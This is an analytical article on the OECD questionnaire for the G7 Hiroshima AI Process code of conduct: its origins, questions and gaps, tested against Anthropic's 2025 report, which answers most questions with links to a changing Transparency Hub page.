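# The OECD reporting framework for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process code of conduct

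## The Hiroshima AI Process and the governments it might inform

The Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) is an initiative on advanced artificial intelligence by the G7, a forum of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States in which the European Union also takes part. It began in May 2023, under Japan's presidency, and by the end of October had produced a voluntary code of conduct with 11 actions for organisations that develop advanced AI systems. Since February 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, has run a public questionnaire in which organisations describe how they follow the code. The reporting framework consists of the questionnaire, its rules and its public website, and an organisation's published answers are its report. The first round produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI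 Reporting Framework* page. A revised form, Version 2.0, came out in May 2026.

The reports are public. Few governments have a frontier developer under their jurisdiction, meaning a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. The rest depend on foreign companies for first-hand information about the most capable systems. A standard public form that those companies fill in could in principle serve these governments well, but its usefulness depends on what the companies write in it and how much of that they had already published elsewhere.

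### From the summit to the code

The process began with a few sentences in the G7's Hiroshima communiqué (2023). In paragraph 38, which covers digital policy in general, the leaders told ministers to set up a working group on generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content). The group was to hold its discussions by the end of the year, with the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI, another international body. The leaders suggested topics including governance, copyright, transparency and foreign disinformation, but did not ask for a code of conduct.

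In the G7's ministerial statement of September 2023, ministers called a code of conduct for developers one of the most urgent priorities for global society and listed ten draft principles on which to base it. On 30 October, the heads of government welcomed the finished guiding principles and code in a G7 leaders' statement (2023) and called on developers to commit to the code. The final text added incident reporting to the fourth principle, which in draft had asked only for responsible information sharing. It also added an eleventh principle on data quality, personal data and intellectual property.

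The guiding principles and the code have the same 11 headings, but the code gives more detail on what a developer should do under each. In a December 2023 statement, G7 ministers extended the principles to everyone who develops, supplies or uses advanced AI, and added a twelfth principle for this wider group, on trustworthy and responsible use. The ministers then combined the principles, the code, an OECD study of generative AI and a set of joint projects into the Comprehensive Policy Framework.

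### What the 11 actions ask

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* describes itself as voluntary guidance for use while governments work on more lasting rules. Companies, universities, charities and public bodies may endorse it, and each country may implement it in its own way.

Actions 1 and 2 cover finding and addressing risks. Developers should test their systems before and after release, partly with independent outsiders, and pay attention to a list of risks that is quite concrete for a diplomatic text. The list includes help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, interference with critical infrastructure, and models that copy themselves or train other models. It also includes bias, disinformation and threats to privacy. After release, developers should watch for flaws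 and misuse, for example by rewarding outsiders who report weaknesses.

Action 6 covers security, especially for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who has them run it. Action 7 calls for watermarks or similar techniques that let people recognise AI-generated content, and action 11 calls for care with training data, personal data and copyrighted work. Action 8 concerns research on risks, action 9 the use of AI in areas such as climate, health and education, and action 10 international technical standards.

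The other three actions concern what developers disclose, and they matter most to governments that depend on developers for information. Under Action 3, developers should "publicly report advanced AI systems' capabilities, limitations and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". They should publish a transparency report for every significant new release, with details of the safety evaluations and the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weak points. Many developers already publish similar information in a system card, a document that accompanies a model and gives its test results, limits and safeguards. Under Action 4, developers should share information on incidents, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards. Under Action 5, they should disclose their policies for governing AI and managing its risks.

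The wording gives developers considerable discretion. Under action 4, companies should share information with "relevant public authorities, as appropriate", and in a way that protects intellectual property. The code does not define which authorities are relevant, so a company could share information only with its home government and still claim to follow the code.

### Italy's presidency and the OECD

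The G7 promised in the code to work on "monitoring tools and mechanisms" that would help organisations stay accountable. Italy took up this work during its 2024 presidency, and at a meeting in Verona and Trento that March, ministers pledged to develop such mechanisms with the OECD's support. The G7's *Ministerial Declaration* (2024) said the monitoring was meant to foster accountability in the development of advanced AI and to help understand the code's impact and effectiveness. It would cover only organisations that had voluntarily committed to the code.

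The G7's digital and technology working group then asked the OECD to design the mechanism, and the leaders backed the plan at their Apulia summit in June. According to the G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process reporting framework* (2024), experts from business, universities, research institutes and civil society contributed to a first draft. The OECD tested the draft between 9 July and 6 September 2024 with 20 organisations from ten countries, including large technology companies, start-ups, research institutes and firms that sell AI auditing. The G7 members saw the results on 18 September. The remaining work for the year included comparing the framework with other reporting schemes, so that companies could avoid duplicate effort, and creating a brand that participants could display. The G7 settled the final form in December, according to *News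 & Updates*, a log kept by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

The OECD built a form on which organisations describe themselves, although "monitoring" normally suggests that someone else is watching. This was probably the only workable design for a voluntary scheme, since companies can decline to take part, but it means that a reader abroad receives the company's own account.

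### The Friends Group and the Partners Community

The G7 also looked for support beyond its members. At an OECD ministerial meeting on 2 May 2024, Japan's prime minister, Kishida Fumio, announced the HAIP Friends Group, a voluntary group of countries that support the process. It started with 49 countries and regions, most of them OECD members, according to *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*. Kenya, Nigeria, Brunei, Cambodia and Viet Nam were among those that joined later in 2024. *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, gives the membership as 66 by March 2026. That total includes Japan, so the group overlaps with the G7.

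Companies and international organisations have a parallel body, the Partners Community, which dates from the Friends Group's first in-person meeting in February 2025 and had 38 members in March 2026. Its members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, the United Nations Development Programme, and two non-profits that follow AI policy, SaferAI and the Center for AI and Digital Policy. On paper, the process brings the companies that build the most capable models together with dozens of governments that have no such company. Cambodia, Laos, Peru and Norway sent ministers or officials of similar rank to the Friends Group's second in-person meeting, in Tokyo in March 2026.

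Those governments get mostly training and discussion from membership. The action plan that the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) adopted in Tokyo contains workshops on the reporting framework, led by the OECD, Japan's communications ministry and Thailand's foreign ministry, along with seminars on AI governance and courses run with the World Bank. Everything in the plan is voluntary, and no item commits a company to give member governments test results or news of incidents that it withholds from the public. Anthropic's entry cites its system cards, its published safety evaluations and its Responsible Scaling Policy. That policy is a safety framework, a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model has them. According to the entry, Anthropic reports on the policy's implementation through the reporting framework. Google's entry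 mentions its model cards, which are also public.

Some governments have channels other than the reports. Japan's AI Safety Institute lists memoranda of cooperation with Anthropic, from October 2025, and OpenAI, from May 2026, on its *活動(International)* page, next to evaluation reports from joint testing exercises. Few members of the Friends Group have an institute that could sign or use such an agreement. The rest have little beyond the public record, which includes the reports made under the framework.

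### Capabilities, risk practices and incidents

A government in this position needs three kinds of information, which correspond roughly to actions 3, 5 and 4 of the code. A company can be open about one and say almost nothing about another.

Capabilities are specific to a model, so information about them has to be updated with each major model. If a new model could find an unknown flaw in widely used software and write a working attack on it, a national cybersecurity agency would want to know before the release or within days of it, because this affects how fast hospitals and banks must install security updates.

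A company's risk practices tend to change more slowly than its models do. These practices include whether anyone outside the product team can stop a release after a bad test result, and what result would oblige them to do so. A ministry choosing a supplier for its tax office could therefore find a description of them useful even when it is several months old, if the company still works that way.

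After an incident, such as the theft of a model's weights, a government needs the date, the system concerned and some idea of whether the damage reaches its own territory. An account that arrives a year later may help it draft a law, but is too late for an emergency response.

The reporting framework suits the second kind of information best. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) point out in *The HAIP Reporting Framework* that most documentation schemes cover a particular model or dataset, whereas this one covers a whole institution. At the launch, the OECD invited organisations to update their reports once a year. A yearly report can describe an institution's chain of command, but it is poorly suited to reporting the abilities of a newly released model, and even less suited to reporting a break-in. Action 3 requests separate transparency reports for each release, which a developer can publish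 without taking part in the OECD scheme.

### Four tests for a statement in a report

To judge what the reports add, the later sections put four tests to individual statements.

- A statement is specific if it names something definite, such as a threshold, a number, a date or the body that takes a decision. "We test our models thoroughly" fails. "An outside firm tests each model for two weeks before release" passes, because a reader could tell if it stopped being true.
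- It is new if the public record did not contain it when the report appeared. A sentence that repeats a system card fails. An answer by link, which sends the reader to another page and leaves the practice itself unstated, nearly always fails too, since the other page is usually public already.
- It is checkable if an outsider could confirm or refute it without taking the company's word. A named auditor would allow this, and so would a feature that anyone can see in the product.
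- It is timely if it reaches the reader while it still holds and while the decision it bears on is still open. How long that is depends on the kind of information: perhaps a year for a management structure, and days for a serious incident.

The second and third tests are hard to pass together. When a company reveals a fact for the first time, often nobody outside the company can confirm it, while the claims that are easiest to check are already documented elsewhere. A statement can pass both tests by disclosing something new and naming a third party who witnessed it, but that is a lot to expect from a voluntary form.

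These tests are this reference's own, and neither the G7 nor the OECD has adopted them. The scheme's declared aims are transparency, comparability between organisations and the spread of good practice. They do not include informing governments that lack a frontier developer, and Bogen and colleagues found uncertainty about who the intended readers were. A report that only gathers old material could therefore fail the test of newness and still do part of what the scheme's designers wanted. It could even help a ministry whose two AI officials have no time to search a dozen company websites, but only if the report itself contains the answers, in a form the officials can compare with other companies' answers.

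## The 2025 questionnaire and what the OECD checks

The OECD used Version 1 of its questionnaire from February 2025 until it launched Version 2.0 in May 2026. Version 1 is a web form with 39 questions in seven sections. The OECD Secretariat, the staff who receive and publish the reports, checks whether each form is complete but not whether the answers are true.

### The pilot and the task force

Before the launch, the OECD piloted a draft with 20 organisations from ten countries. Five were G7 members (Canada, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) and the other five were Denmark, Israel, the Netherlands, Spain and Switzerland. No organisations from France or Italy took part, although Italy held the G7 presidency. The pilot began on 9 July 2024 according to the G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), but on 19 July according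 to the OECD's call for participants. It ended on 6 September.

The draft, the OECD's *Reporting Framework for the International Code of Conduct* (2024), followed the code action by action, with the text of each action above the questions about it. A company explaining how it identified the risks in action 1 could therefore see the whole list, from biological weapons to self-replicating models. Many questions had boxes to tick and a space for details.

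Participants praised the draft's coverage but found it laborious to complete. According to the OECD's *Towards a Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process Code of Conduct Reporting Framework* (2024), 14 organisations wanted the OECD to merge repetitive questions. Thirteen wanted more flexible formatting, such as bullet points or hyperlinks, and 12 wanted clearer instructions, including word limits and examples. Nine asked for explanations of terms such as "unreasonable risks" and "significant incidents". Four worried about disclosing confidential or commercially sensitive information.

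For Version 1, the OECD regrouped the questions by theme and cut much of the repetition. The published form still has no glossary. In question 1a, organisations must explain how they themselves classify "unreasonable risks", one of the terms participants had asked the OECD to explain.

The OECD cut some detail along with the repetition. In the pilot, it asked "What metrics are employed for quantitative risk evaluation?" In Version 1, it asks only whether an organisation uses metrics, and with what caveats. It also dropped a question about when in a system's life evaluations take place, but added one on the sources of training data and another on research to reduce social and environmental risks.

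Seventeen organisations sat on a task force that helped shape the framework. The OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process* page lists them:

- Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, which all develop AI models
- the technology companies Databricks, iGenius, Leonardo, NEC, NTT and OpenText
- the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, the French measurement and testing laboratory LNE, and the non-profit SaferAI

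Many of the companies with the most to disclose therefore helped decide what the OECD would ask. This probably made the questions easier to answer and the scheme easier to join. It also gave the companies a chance to keep awkward questions out, though nothing in the OECD's published account shows that they did. Bogen and colleagues found that fewer than half of the 17 reported in the first cycle.

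### Launch and submission

When the OECD launched the framework on 7 February 2025, it named 13 companies that had already pledged to report (OECD, 2025). Six were American (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce) and seven were Japanese (Fujitsu, KDDI, NEC, NTT, Preferred Networks, Rakuten and SoftBank). Meta and Mistral AI, which had both sat on the task force, were not on the list.

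The first deadline was 15 April, after which organisations could report at any time. By the end of April the OECD had published 19 reports. *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025) lists them by organisation. Every company that had pledged is on the list except Amazon.

To report, an employee creates an account with a name, job title and work email address, which the OECD uses to authenticate the answers. The employee can save the form and finish it later, whereas pilot participants had to submit everything in one session. At the end, the organisation ticks a box to confirm that the information is accurate to the best of its knowledge.

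### The seven sections

The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* lists all the questions and the actions of the code that each section covers. The examples below are paraphrases.

| Section | Questions | Actions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Risk identification and evaluation | 8 | 1, 4, 6, 10 | How do you test whether a system is fit to leave development? (1c) |
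| 2. Risk management and information security | 8 | 1, 2, 4, 6, 10, 11 | How do tests influence what you do about a risk? (2b) |
| 3. Transparency reporting | 5 | 3, 4, 5, 10, 11 | Do you provide information about the sources of your training data? (3d) |
| 4. Governance and incident management | 8 | 2, 4, 5, 10, 11 | Do you report information on incidents publicly? (4f) |
| 5. Content authentication and provenance | 2 | 7, 10 | How can users know that they are dealing with your AI system? (5a) |
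| 6. Research and investment in safety | 4 | 1, 7, 8 | What research are you pursuing to reduce social or environmental risks from AI? (6d) |
| 7. Human and global interests | 4 | 9 | Do you support training that helps people understand AI? (7b) |

Sections 1, 2 and 4 contain 24 of the 39 questions, and most of these concern a company's risk practices. Section 7 is mainly for describing socially beneficial work, such as projects that support the United Nations Sustainable Development Goals.

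Many of the 39 questions have several parts, so the OECD asks about more than 39 things. Question 1e combines three fairly separate matters: whether the organisation uses metrics to evaluate risk, whether a wide range of people can report incidents to it, and whether it rewards those who do. A company with a well-known reward scheme could describe it at length and cover metrics in one line.

Eighteen of the questions begin with a part that can be answered yes or no. In most of these, the OECD then asks how or requests examples. Question 3d, on whether an organisation provides information about the sources of its training data, has no such follow-up, so "yes" is a complete answer.

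### Model weights, from the code to the form

Question 2g of the OECD questionnaire closely follows action 6 of the G7 code. Under action 6, developers should keep model weights in a secure environment with limited access, to reduce the risks of unsanctioned release and unauthorised access. They should also have a process for managing vulnerabilities, review their security regularly and run a programme to detect insider threats. Question 2g covers all of these measures in five numbered parts.

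The parts differ in how specific an answer they require. Part iv reads "How often are security measures reviewed?", and a reply such as "every six months" would be specific enough. A company could answer part ii, on protecting model weights, by writing that only employees who need access have it. It would not have to say how many employees that is, what kind of attacker its defences should withstand, or whether an outside firm has ever tried to break in.

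The OECD also changed the emphasis of this question after the pilot. The draft mentioned unsanctioned release and unauthorised access, as the code does, but part ii of the final question drops both phrases and opens with the protection of "the most valuable IP and trade secrets". A foreign government has more reason to worry about release and theft than about a developer's intellectual property, because criminals could use a stolen model against its hospitals or banks.

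### What organisations can leave out

A company can answer all 39 questions without giving any benchmark results (models' scores on standard tests). Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, does not appear on the form, although it is a rough guide to capability. Unreleased models appear only in question 2g, as property to protect, and a company need not disclose whether it has any or what they can do. No question covers a company's internal use of its own models, such as for writing code or doing research, or the capabilities it expects its next models to have. A company may report on the organisation as a whole, so it does not have to name its models.

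The form also leaves out the most serious risks in action 1 of the code, such as biological weapons, offensive cyber capabilities and self-replicating models. Question 1b refers instead to "vulnerabilities, incidents, emerging risks and misuse". Companies can mention in their answers that they test models for help with biological weapons, but a company that runs no such tests can complete the section without revealing that.

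Similarly, the OECD asks how an organisation documents incidents and shares information about them (questions 4d to 4f), but not how many there were, when they happened or which systems they affected. A developer whose model weights were stolen last month could truthfully describe its procedures without mentioning the theft.

Confidentiality explains some of these omissions. In a disclaimer, the OECD tells organisations not to include confidential or proprietary data, which for many companies would rule out details of training compute and unreleased models. This also makes it harder for a report to contain anything new, although a company may still have unpublished facts that aren't secret. Confidentiality cannot explain the absence of benchmark results, since developers publish many of them. The OECD probably designed the form to describe institutions and expected readers to find results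 in the documents that accompany each model.

### Published documentation: question 3a

Question 3a, which comes from action 3 on transparency reports, is the closest thing on the form to a question about capabilities. The OECD asks whether an organisation publishes clear documentation on the capabilities, limitations and suitable uses of its systems. It then asks how often the organisation updates these documents, how they reflect new releases, and which of several kinds of information they contain. These include the results of safety evaluations and red-teaming, assessments of effects on society, and significant limitations in performance.

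A full answer would direct readers to the company's documents. An official could learn that a company issues a system card with each major model, that the card includes red-teaming results, and where to find it. Anyone could check the answer by opening the documents.

The results can stay in those documents. A company that writes "yes, in our system cards" and adds a link has answered the main question as the OECD wrote it. The company does not have to explain why a particular test is missing, list models it released without documentation, or say how long after a model's release it published the system card.

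The pilot version of this question had a checkbox for each kind of information, so a reader could have seen at once which ones a company had left empty. In Version 1, companies answer in prose, so a reader has to compare the answer with the OECD's list to see what is missing.

### Who may report, and what the Secretariat checks

To submit a report, an organisation must be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that adheres to the OECD's Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence, an intergovernmental standard from 2019, according to the OECD's published rules. By Bogen and colleagues' count, this excluded organisations from 13 members of the HAIP Friends Group: Brunei, Bulgaria, Cambodia, Croatia, Cyprus, Indonesia, Kenya, Laos, Malaysia, Nigeria, Thailand, the United Arab Emirates and Viet Nam. It is unclear whether organisations from the three EU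 members on this list are excluded, because the EU adheres to the Recommendation. Thailand's foreign ministry helps to lead the Friends Group's workshops on the framework, but on this count a Thai company could not submit a report. Officials in all 13 countries can still read the reports.

The rules set no minimum for the size of an organisation or the capability of its systems. The G7 wrote the code for developers of the most advanced AI, but the first 19 reports included one from Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea.

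The Secretariat checks that the organisation is based in an eligible country, that it has answered all the questions, and that its links and other supporting materials are accessible. Under the rules, it "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions". For example, if a company writes that independent experts test every model before release and links to its home page, the answer passes as long as the link works, even if the page contains nothing about testing. The rules also don't specify whether a company must answer every part of a question such as 1e.

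The OECD may also request "additional non-public supporting information". Under the rules, this is the scheme's only way to get information that companies do not publish. The rules do not specify what would prompt such a request, what the OECD would do with the reply, or whether any government would see it. The OECD's pages on the framework record no request of this kind, and Bogen and colleagues mention none in their study of the first cycle. This is weak evidence that the OECD has never made one, since such a request might itself stay private. Even if the OECD does make these requests, a foreign ministry could not count on benefiting from them.

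### The HAIP Brand and removal from the list

Organisations that commit to the code and complete the form appear on a public list, the HAIP Brand, with their names, logos and reports. According to the OECD's *HAIP Brand* page, the brand's symbol combines a cherry blossom for Japan's G7 presidency, an olive tree for Italy's, and roots in the shape of a neural network. The OECD states that a listing neither endorses an organisation's practices nor certifies that it complies with the code, but a procurement official who sees the symbol on a supplier's website may not know this.

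The OECD may remove an organisation on any of four grounds:

- The organisation is not based in an eligible country.
- It has not completed the form for more than a year.
- It does not respond in time to a request for a complementary submission, an addition between its regular reports.
- It acted in a way that does not match its report, or gave information that was not accurate and true to the best of its knowledge.

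The second ground is stricter than the OECD's launch announcement, which said that organisations were "welcome to update their reports annually". The rules require them to report at least every 12 months. The OECD (2026) launched Version 2.0 on 28 May 2026, so a company that had reported by the April 2025 deadline and then waited for the new form was already late by then.

The third ground does not clearly cover the OECD's requests for non-public information, which the rules list separately from complementary submissions. A company that declined such a request might therefore stay on the list.

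The fourth ground is the only one that concerns the truth of a report. The rules do not specify who would establish that a company had broken its word, and they include no complaints procedure. The Secretariat does not check substance, so the evidence would probably have to come from outside, for example from a journalist, regulator or former employee. The OECD's published pages record no removals. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* page repeats the rules on checks and removal unchanged.

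### Arguments over a light design

The OECD presents the framework as a way to spread good practice. The OECD's *How the G7's new AI reporting framework could shape the future* identifies the main benefits as a standard format, less duplicate reporting for companies that work under several sets of rules, and a growing body of public knowledge about managing risk. Companies can contribute to all of these without passing an audit. Business at OECD, which represents companies' views to the organisation, supported the framework on similar terms. Its 2025 *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* describes reporting as voluntary and "at the discretion of individual organizations".

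Ema and colleagues argue that the framework should give companies "credit for transparency efforts", and that other mechanisms may be better suited to external audits. They fear that simple scores or rankings would discourage companies from taking part. They base this view on interviews with 11 companies that had reported, mostly with the people who wrote the answers. These people know how much work the form takes, but they have an interest in keeping it easy.

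Most members of the scheme's own task force did not report in the first cycle, even though the scheme had no checks on substance. Fear of verification therefore cannot be the only reason companies stay away, though a stricter scheme might still have lost some of those that did report.

The main objection is that readers have to rely on the companies' own accounts of what they do. Bogen and colleagues judged most of the answers difficult to verify, and recommended that organisations disclose which parts of a report an independent auditor had examined, who did the work, when, and what they found. Version 1 has no question about such audits. Question 1f covers outside help in assessing risks, not outside checks on the report.

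Their proposal would leave the auditing to others and require few of the Secretariat's resources. The OECD could also have asked for more facts without verifying them. It can't practically inspect dozens of companies through a voluntary form, but it could have asked each one which outside party last tested its models, and on what date. The Secretariat would not have had to check the answers, because the tester could have contradicted a false one.

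## Anthropic's 2025 report, which mostly links to its own website

Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, answered all 39 questions of Version 1. In 33 of the answers it only referred readers to its own website, and all 33 refer to the Transparency Hub, a group of pages about its safety and security work. Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is dated 15 April, the day of the OECD's first deadline. The copy on the OECD's separate transparency site (Anthropic, 2025) is dated 22 April, but the answers are the same.

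### Counting the answers

An answer counts as an answer by link if it contains nothing about Anthropic's own practice apart from references to other pages.

| Type of answer | Number | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| References to other pages only | 33 | All the rest |
| A statement and a reference to the Hub | 3 | 3a, 4a, 4f |
| A statement without a reference to the Hub | 3 | 1d, 4b, 5a |

Answer 7c, on the United Nations Sustainable Development Goals, is borderline because Anthropic adds that the linked section describes its use of Constitutional AI, a method of training models to follow written principles. That description has little to do with the Goals, so 7c still counts as a link here. A more generous reader could count it as more than a link, which would make the split 32 to seven.

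The links are most common in sections 1, 2 and 4, which mainly concern risk practices, where a government would most want answers. Anthropic answered 20 of the 24 questions there with links, including all eight on risk management and information security. It also left the optional comment field at the end of each of the seven sections empty.

Three examples show the range:

| What the OECD asked | What Anthropic answered |
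|---|---|
| 1c. How do you test whether a system is fit to leave development? | A reference to the Hub's section on "Internal and External Risk Assessments" |
| 2g. How do you secure your systems, including model weights? (five parts) | "Please see the 'Cybersecurity and Insider Threat Safeguards' section of our Transparency Hub", and a reference to a second section on risk |
| 4b. Do you train staff on your risk policies, and how? | Yes, with two sentences on what the training covers and when it takes place |

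### The six answers with content

Answer 4b is the most informative. All staff receive security and privacy training when they join and every year after, and must confirm that they have read the policies. New employees also learn about the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's safety framework, and company-wide meetings include updates on it. The archived copies of the Hub page do not mention any of this, so it may have been new to the public. An outsider could hardly check it without asking employees. A foreign ministry also learns rather little from it, because an employee can know the policy well and still have no power to stop a release.

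In its Partners Community entry, Anthropic cites the framework as its channel for reporting on the policy's implementation. But the training is the only detail of that implementation that the company wrote out in 2025. For the rest, it referred to the policy's section on the Hub.

In answer 4f, on sharing information about incidents, Anthropic mentions an agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that it helped to found. The agreement covers "threats, vulnerabilities, and capability advances unique to frontier AI". The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* used the same phrase on 28 March 2025, 18 days before the date on Anthropic's report, so the statement is specific and checkable but not new. According to the announcement, only member companies receive the information, which includes capabilities that could help someone build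 biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. A government without a frontier developer therefore learns from the answer that a warning system exists, but is not part of that system. The OECD had also asked whether Anthropic reports incidents publicly. For this, the answer refers readers to the Hub, where the relevant section does not mention public incident reports.

In answer 3a, on published documentation, Anthropic states that it publishes a system card or an addendum with each model release, and that its public documents contain every kind of information on the OECD's list. Anyone can check both claims against the documents, although the second is broad, since the list includes risks to human rights. The answer contains no findings about any model.

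The other three answers add less. In 5a, Anthropic lists ways users learn that they are dealing with an AI system, such as reminders at sign-up, which anyone with an account could already see. In 4a, it cites its mission and its legal status as a public benefit corporation, but does not say when it updates its policies, which was half of the question. Question 1d asks whether the company uses incident reports to identify risks, and the full answer is "yes".

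### Following the link on model weights

In 2025, readers had to go to the Hub to learn how Anthropic protected its model weights. The nearest surviving text is an archived copy marked as last updated on 19 November 2024 (Anthropic, 2024). Its security section covers security controls, outside assessments, threat modelling (working out who might attack and how), research on resistance to manipulation, supplier checks, and features for business customers.

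These items answer some parts of question 2g better than others. On cybersecurity risks (part i), Anthropic states that its threat model covers the techniques of serious attackers, including nation-states. On vulnerabilities (part iii), the second section named in the answer describes a disclosure policy and two private programmes that reward people who find flaws. On how often the company reviews its security (part iv), the page uses the words "regular" and "periodically" but gives no interval. Neither section mentions model weights (part ii) or a programme to detect insider threats (part v), even though "Insider Threat" appears in the heading.

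In another section of the page, on external testing, Anthropic does write that it protects its models with two-party controls, checks on each user's access and multifactor authentication. It refers to this section in answer 2c but not in 2g, so a reader who followed the directions in 2g exactly would miss it.

Anthropic had explained two-party control far better two years earlier, in its July 2023 blog post *Frontier Model Security*. The post recommended that nobody have permanent access to critical systems. An employee who needs access would ask a colleague for it, give a business reason, and receive it for a limited time. Anthropic wrote that it was still implementing these controls. The Hub describes them as in place, so the company seems to have made progress, which the OECD report alone would not have shown.

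Anthropic had also used a link to answer a similar question from the British government. *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries* (October 2023) covers nine topics. On model weights, *Security controls including securing model weights* briefly states the company's position and links to a blog post, apparently the one from July, which at least has a fixed date.

### The same link a year later

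Anthropic last updated the Hub page on 23 July 2026. The link from answer 2g now leads to a section called "Cybersecurity Safeguards", whose title no longer includes "Insider Threat". The section first covers a programme that gives security professionals access to certain models, then Project Glasswing, through which selected organisations use the Mythos Preview model for defence. It doesn't mention nation-states, and neither did the version dated 28 August 2025, which referred to "sophisticated threat actors" instead (Anthropic, 2025).

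The page does now mention model weights in a different section, where Anthropic writes that its Frontier Compliance Framework covers how it protects them. Anthropic published that framework in December 2025, eight months after its report to the OECD, but a reader could easily mistake it for part of the 2025 answer.

Privacy is a clearer case, because the practice itself changed. In answers 2f and 3c, Anthropic refers readers to the Hub's section on personal data. According to the archived copy, the company did not by default train its models on users' prompts or the replies to them. This applied to free users, Pro subscribers and API customers. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) presents the new policy, introduced in August 2025, as a choice for users of the Free, Pro and Max plans, who can allow or refuse the use of their chats for training. The change did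 not apply to commercial, government or API customers. According to the current Hub page, customers can opt out of training in their account settings.

*Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) describes the change more bluntly, as a move from opt-in to opt-out. The change matters to a public body whose staff use personal accounts, for example to summarise a draft law. The OECD report's date and wording have not changed, but its privacy answers now link to a different policy.

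A link to a changing page therefore prevents comparison over time. If Anthropic gave the same reference in two successive yearly reports, a researcher comparing them would find no difference, even if the default for millions of chats had changed in between. A researcher could also see a change where there was none. Five of the 2025 answers refer to a section called "Information Sharing on Risks and Threats", which Anthropic has since renamed "Information Sharing on Risks", so a new report could cite a different title for the same practice.

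Links also weaken the OECD's power to remove organisations whose conduct does not match their reports. If a company writes only "please see our Hub", its report contains no statement that its conduct could contradict, and the company can edit the Hub whenever its practice changes.

### Recovering the 2025 text

Most of the old text is still available. Anthropic links to archived copies at the foot of the current page, one for each half-year since January 2025. The OECD's rules don't require this, and it makes comparisons like the ones above possible. But the OECD report links to the live page, so a reader has to know that the copies exist and choose the right one.

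The exact wording on 15 April 2025 is still uncertain. The copy marked November 2024 mentions the Anthropic Economic Index, a study of how people use Claude at work, which Anthropic launched in February 2025. The company must therefore have edited the page after the date printed on it. The text is probably close to what a reader saw in April.

Half-yearly copies can also miss changes that the company soon reverses. Around the start of March 2025, Anthropic deleted from the Hub several commitments it had made with the Biden administration in 2023, apparently without notice. OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website* attributes the discovery to The Midas Project, a watchdog group. Jack Clark, a co-founder, then said the company still intended to honour the commitments, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments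 To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). Both archived copies from 2025 list the 2023 White House commitments, so Anthropic seems to have restored them by August at the latest. Neither copy shows that they were removed, or whether they were still missing when the company reported to the OECD a few weeks after the deletion.

Outsiders can fill part of this gap. Wheeler works for Open Terms Archive, which tracks changes to companies' terms, and The Midas Project noticed the deletion within days. But both depend on someone watching the right page, and a ministry with two AI officials is unlikely to do that itself.

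### The case for one maintained page

Anthropic worked this way because it meant the Hub to serve many transparency schemes and voluntary commitments at once. When Anthropic (2025) launched the Hub on 27 February 2025, it complained that these schemes and commitments were creating a growing number of documentation requirements. Under most sections of the page, the company lists the commitments to which the text relates, including the G7 code. One could even regard the Hub as Anthropic's real report on the code, published seven weeks before the form was due. On that view, the answers fail the test of newness partly because the company published early, which is hardly a reason to criticise it.

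A single page also reduces the risk that a company tells the OECD one thing and another body something else. Anthropic referred to the Hub again in its answers on whistleblowing and external testing for the *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025), run by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has experts grade AI companies on safety.

The linked text can be more detailed than a typical answer on a form. On external testing, the archived page names the British and American AI safety institutes and METR, a non-profit that evaluates models, and these bodies could deny the claims. By August 2025, Anthropic had also added a description of three channels through which employees can raise safety concerns, one of them anonymous. Readers who followed the April report's link to "Post-Deployment Monitoring" that autumn therefore found information that Anthropic could not have included in the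 spring.

A single page can still be inconsistent. In the earliest archived copy, Anthropic states that it publishes a model card or addendum with each new model release, but elsewhere that it publishes a card only with each new model family. By August 2025, the first statement also referred to model families. Answer 3a, which Anthropic wrote out in the form, still has "each model release". The change doesn't prove that the company now documents fewer models, but it gives readers a reason to ask. They can notice it only because the OECD holds a fixed sentence to compare with the page.

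The Future of Life Institute also got a more useful reply by asking a narrower question. It asked whether companies have a written policy of notifying outside authorities when a model exceeds their threshold for unacceptable risk. Anthropic replied that it notifies the US government when a model requires safeguards at ASL-3, a stricter level of protection under its scaling policy, or above, and referred to the policy for details. This information was probably already public, but other governments could find no equally direct statement in the OECD report of whom Anthropic notifies.

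### The tests applied to the links

The 33 links are not specific answers to the OECD's form, because they would read the same whether Anthropic's practices were excellent or poor, and they add nothing new. Some of the linked text is specific and checkable, such as the names of outside testers, but it is on the Hub, which any official could have read without the OECD.

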